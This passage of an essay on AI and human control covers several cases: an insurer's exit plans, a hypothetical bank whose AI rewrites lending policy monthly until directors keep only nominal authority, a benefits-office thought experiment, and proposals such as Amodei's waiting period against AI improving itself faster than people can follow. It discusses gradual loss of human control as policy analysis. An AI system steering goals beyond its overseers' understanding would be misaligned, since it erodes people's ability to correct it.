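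The rules do much less to preserve skill. They let a firm plan either to bring the work back in-house or to move it to another supplier, so an insurer can comply by planning to replace one company's AI with another's. This protects the insurer if its supplier goes bankrupt or doubles its prices, but not if both suppliers use the same faulty underlying model, or if the insurer decides that people should judge these claims after all. A supervisor could close much of this gap by requiring insurers, when they test their exit plans, to have their own staff handle a week of urgent claims with the software off.

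## Who sets the goals, and whether human control is worth its cost

An insurer could lose control of which claims it pays and why, even if its staff can still settle urgent claims by hand. People can keep approving decisions long after they have stopped setting the goals those decisions serve.

### A policy that changes every month

Suppose the baker's bank has excellent clerks. They have time to read every file, nobody punishes them for disagreeing with the software, and a clerk approves every loan and refusal. The directors have asked an AI system to keep the lending policy as profitable as possible. It rewrites the policy each month, and the directors adopt every version because the earlier ones made money.

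Suppose a bank's AI system finds that loans to bakeries and corner shops take as much work as large loans and earn less, so it cuts the money set aside for them by 3% each month. Each cut is too small to prompt a meeting, but after two years the bank lends small businesses less than half of what it used to (0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48). No person decided on that reduction, although a clerk signed every refusal and each one was correct under that month's policy.

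Better clerks would not help, because the formula for whether a reviewer lowers the error rate assumes a fixed definition of error, and at this bank the monthly rewrite sets that definition. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority often begins before any final decision, when a system turns need into a predicted cost or opportunity into an eligibility threshold. Ji also criticizes research on human oversight for focusing mostly on whether the professional judges well and neglecting whether the person being judged can question the terms. The baker could appeal the bank's refusal, but whoever hears the appeal has to apply the same policy.

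The directors did set the goal, which was profit, and human committees were cutting small-business lending long before AI. But the goal of profit leaves almost everything else undecided, and committee members would at least have known what they were cutting and could have explained it to a shareholder. These directors could restore the money tomorrow if they noticed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they have kept formal authority over the policy but given up real authority.

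This matters little at one bank, because the baker can go to another. If every bank's system finds the same saving, the loss becomes collective, because directors who restored the money would earn less than their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions can drift away from human interests even when each AI system does what its owner specified. An inspector who tested the banks' systems one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

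### The case against requiring a person

If AI decides better than people do, requiring a person to decide can harm the people the rule is supposed to protect. Reviewers can add errors, as the physicians in the dermatology experiment did. They also take time. If officials spend six minutes on each of a million benefit claims a year, families have to wait for 100,000 hours of work. People also bring their own biases. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals favored women when they chose without AI.

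The harm from keeping humans in control falls on particular people. If officials wrongly refuse 60 families in a thousand and software would wrongly refuse 30, insisting on officials leaves 30 more families without money they were owed. Knowing that a human made the mistake would be little comfort to them. People already let computers do a bank's arithmetic without asking clerks to redo it by hand to keep humans in control.

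Some people would extend the argument from single cases to goals. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours grants that some futures in which people have lost control could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems running society expertly and humans flourishing. Anyone who cares only about how well people live would have no reason to object, provided it lasted.

This argument depends on AI making better decisions than people, which Vaccaro and colleagues found varies with the task. It therefore can't justify removing people everywhere. But where AI has measurably performed better, those who want to leave the decision to a person have to justify doing so.

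### Legitimacy, responsibility and insurance

One reply is that good results do not give anyone the right to rule. The philosopher John Danaher makes this argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government by algorithm. He adapts the philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by experts, which holds that even if some people know best, others may reasonably refuse to accept them as rulers. Danaher argues that the legitimacy of public decisions depends partly on whether people can take part in making them and understand them. A system too complicated for anyone to follow threatens both, even if its decisions are good.

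Danaher is pessimistic about remedies. Keeping algorithms out of government would mean losing their benefits, and he doubts that human review or technology that improves people's own understanding would be enough.

At the Vatican on October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned AI researchers against giving AI agents legal personhood or rights and said that the people who develop them must clearly bear responsibility for what the agents do, according to AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026). Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that he also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight.

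Concern for dignity supports the demand for human oversight. Someone about to lose their freedom has a claim to be judged by a being that understands what losing it means. But an oversight requirement is less strict than a requirement that a human make the decision, and a supervisor "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene, might satisfy it.

Human control can also serve as insurance. The AI may decide well today, but its goals could prove wrong later because its designers measured the wrong thing or because the country changed. If people have kept the power to change the goals, they can repair the damage. In the years when nothing goes wrong, they still have to put up with whatever errors and delays human control adds.

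### A benefits office that nobody can vote out

A hypothetical country puts an AI system in charge of its benefits office, which handles a million claims a year. Officials used to get 6% of claims wrong, and the AI gets 3% wrong. The constitution forbids anyone to change the system's rules or switch it off, to keep politicians from meddling before elections.

Suppose there is some chance that the system's goals prove wrong after ten years. For example, work may have changed so much that the system's definition of a disability no longer makes sense, and from then on it gets 20% of claims wrong. The table shows the number of wrong decisions over 20 years.

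| Who decides | If the AI's goals stay right | If they go wrong after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| AI that nobody can remove | 600,000 | 2,300,000 |
| AI that voters replace with officials after two bad years | 600,000 | 1,180,000 |

If all errors count equally, the permanent AI office is preferable to the officials as long as the chance of its goals going wrong is below about 35%, a higher risk than most people would expect to accept. But the AI office that voters can remove does better than the officials in both columns, and better than the permanent office whenever there is any risk of the goals going wrong. The table assumes that voters act only when something is wrong. Real voters sometimes scrap things that work, and each year without a sound AI office would add 30,000 errors.

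Human control would not be needed as insurance if everyone knew the AI was reliable in the sense that its goals would stay right forever. But it is hard to see how anyone could know that. Tests can show that the AI applies today's rules correctly, but the insurance is for when those rules turn out to be wrong.

The argument from legitimacy holds even if the AI is perfectly reliable, because deciding which errors are worse is a political choice. Suppose the officials' 60,000 errors a year were 15,000 wrongful refusals and 45,000 wrongful payments, while the AI's 30,000 are 25,000 wrongful refusals and 5,000 wrongful payments. The AI makes half as many errors, but 10,000 more families a year go without money they were owed. If wrongly refusing a family is more than four times as bad as wrongly paying one, the officials did better. Citizens disagree about how to weigh the two errors, but the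 constitution has stopped them from deciding, and a more reliable system would only carry out its designers' choice more faithfully.

Democracies already give a lot of power to unelected people, such as judges and central bankers. But legislatures can amend the laws that judges apply, and most can change their central bank's mandate, though sometimes with difficulty. Legitimacy therefore requires that citizens can change the rules through someone they elect, but not that elected people, or any people, decide each claim.

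People can still be responsible in a similar way. Families whose claims the AI gets wrong will want someone to answer for it, and a minister could do so without deciding any claims herself, as long as she could correct the system. At the permanent office she can't correct it, so holding her responsible would only make her a scapegoat.

The argument from dignity is much weaker for benefits decisions. A family wrongly refused benefits is still short of the rent, even if the official was kind, and these decisions are not obviously on Leo's list. Dignity is a reason to let claimants choose a human hearing, as long as the office tells them that officials make more mistakes. The argument is stronger for prison sentences, because part of the purpose of a trial is for the community to hold one of its members to account.

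### Keeping control of the goals

The thought experiment leaves a strong argument for human control over rules and goals, and a weaker one for having a human decide every case. Several proposals aim for this collective control, but they differ in how directly they address the goals.

Kulveit and colleagues propose first measuring how much influence people still have. They would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend unsupervised. In politics, they would track how complex laws have become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. Statistical offices could collect such figures, and financial regulators could make listed companies report them. Competition between countries does little to hinder this because collecting the figures takes few resources,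 although few governments would publish figures about their armies.

A bigger problem is that the lender would truthfully report that people approve 100% of its loans. The number of the AI's policy changes that the directors altered or rejected last year would be more useful, but it would be as hard to interpret as a clerk's override rate.

A limit on AI ownership of assets would stop software from building up its own wealth. Company registries and banks could enforce it by refusing to serve a company that no person controls. But the company could hire someone to pose as its owner, or register in a country without the limit. Small countries have long earned fees by registering foreign companies and ships on easy terms, and some would probably do the same for AI. The limit also would not affect the lender, because all its shareholders are human.

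Kulveit and colleagues would also tax AI-generated revenue and use some of the money to subsidize human participation in important sectors. Tax authorities would first have to decide which revenue AI generates. Suppose they tax the revenue from every loan that no person reviewed. In the earlier examples, the bank earned $300 on a small loan, and a human review cost $3.95 more than a check by a second AI system. A tax of 1.4%, or $4.20 on that loan, would make it cheaper to bring the clerk back. But she could satisfy the rule by pressing a key, so the bank would have a financial reason to keep the kind of nominal reviewer that courts have tried to see through. A tax on all lending revenue, with the proceeds spent on training people, would avoid this problem but would no longer discourage automation.

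Companies can move taxable profits abroad, so a country that taxes AI alone may lose the revenue. Governments can cooperate on this to some extent. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies, but the United States later won its own multinationals an exemption from the main rules. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if people live on what the state hands out from such taxes, the state gains economic leverage over them.

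The most direct way to keep people setting the goals is to reserve some decisions for elected bodies. Courts could enforce this by striking down rules on those matters that the legislature didn't make. Germany's constitutional court already requires parliament to decide essential matters, especially those that affect basic rights, instead of leaving them to officials. For the benefits office, such matters could include the level of payments, the weight given to wrongful refusals, and whether anyone may make the system permanent.

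Legislators could still adopt an AI's draft unread, just as the bank's directors do. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also want faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI output that people can understand. The pressure from other countries depends on the subject. A rival gains little if a parliament debates disability benefits for a year, but it might gain a great deal if the parliament had to approve each change to the country's missile defenses.

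### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Companies, rather than parliaments, mostly decide how fast to build more capable AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the law to limit that freedom. In November 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. The legislation would also slow development, partly by making companies wait before using a new model to help build its successor. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the wait as 60 to 90 days.

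Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter post *AI* that Amodei's plan would let the government block a training run as well as a release, which comes close to requiring a license to train. Amodei would also have a qualified agency hold back models that reach certain capability levels without matching safeguards.

The waiting period is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of only 14 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the short wait to pressure from investors and rivals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it hopelessly inadequate and wants the company to stop altogether. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would follow once AI begins to improve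 itself. Waiting 14 days for each would give people 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would give them 12 to 18 months. Amodei recommends a longer wait than his company observes, which supports his argument that only a law can make everyone comply.

Congress would have to pass that law and the president sign it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of many small, specialized models cannot.

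This is a fair criticism of audits, because a $2 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year but 20% of the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million. It doesn't apply well to the waiting period, which most burdens whoever has the most advanced model and doesn't affect a startup that is nowhere near the frontier.

Much therefore depends on which models the law covers. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks had attacked an earlier bill in October, drafted by Anthropic, that treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. As computing gets cheaper, more startups would cross a fixed threshold like that. A threshold that rises with the frontier would prevent this, but it would also exempt dangerous models that aren't the newest. VandeHei and Allen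 note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and alter.

OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that it names no government role and no means of enforcement. It gives a reason for limits that would hold even if AI were perfectly aligned with human wishes: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The lender's directors have a small version of this problem, because if they can't follow why the policy changed, they can't tell whether they would have wanted the change.

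Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The same concern counts against his waiting period. If a foreign laboratory is six months behind and doesn't wait, two waits of 90 days use up the lead. He therefore wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China while it negotiates with China on safety. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact under which humans must always control AI. No international body can yet order a laboratory in California or Beijing to wait. Leo said at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, as Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports.
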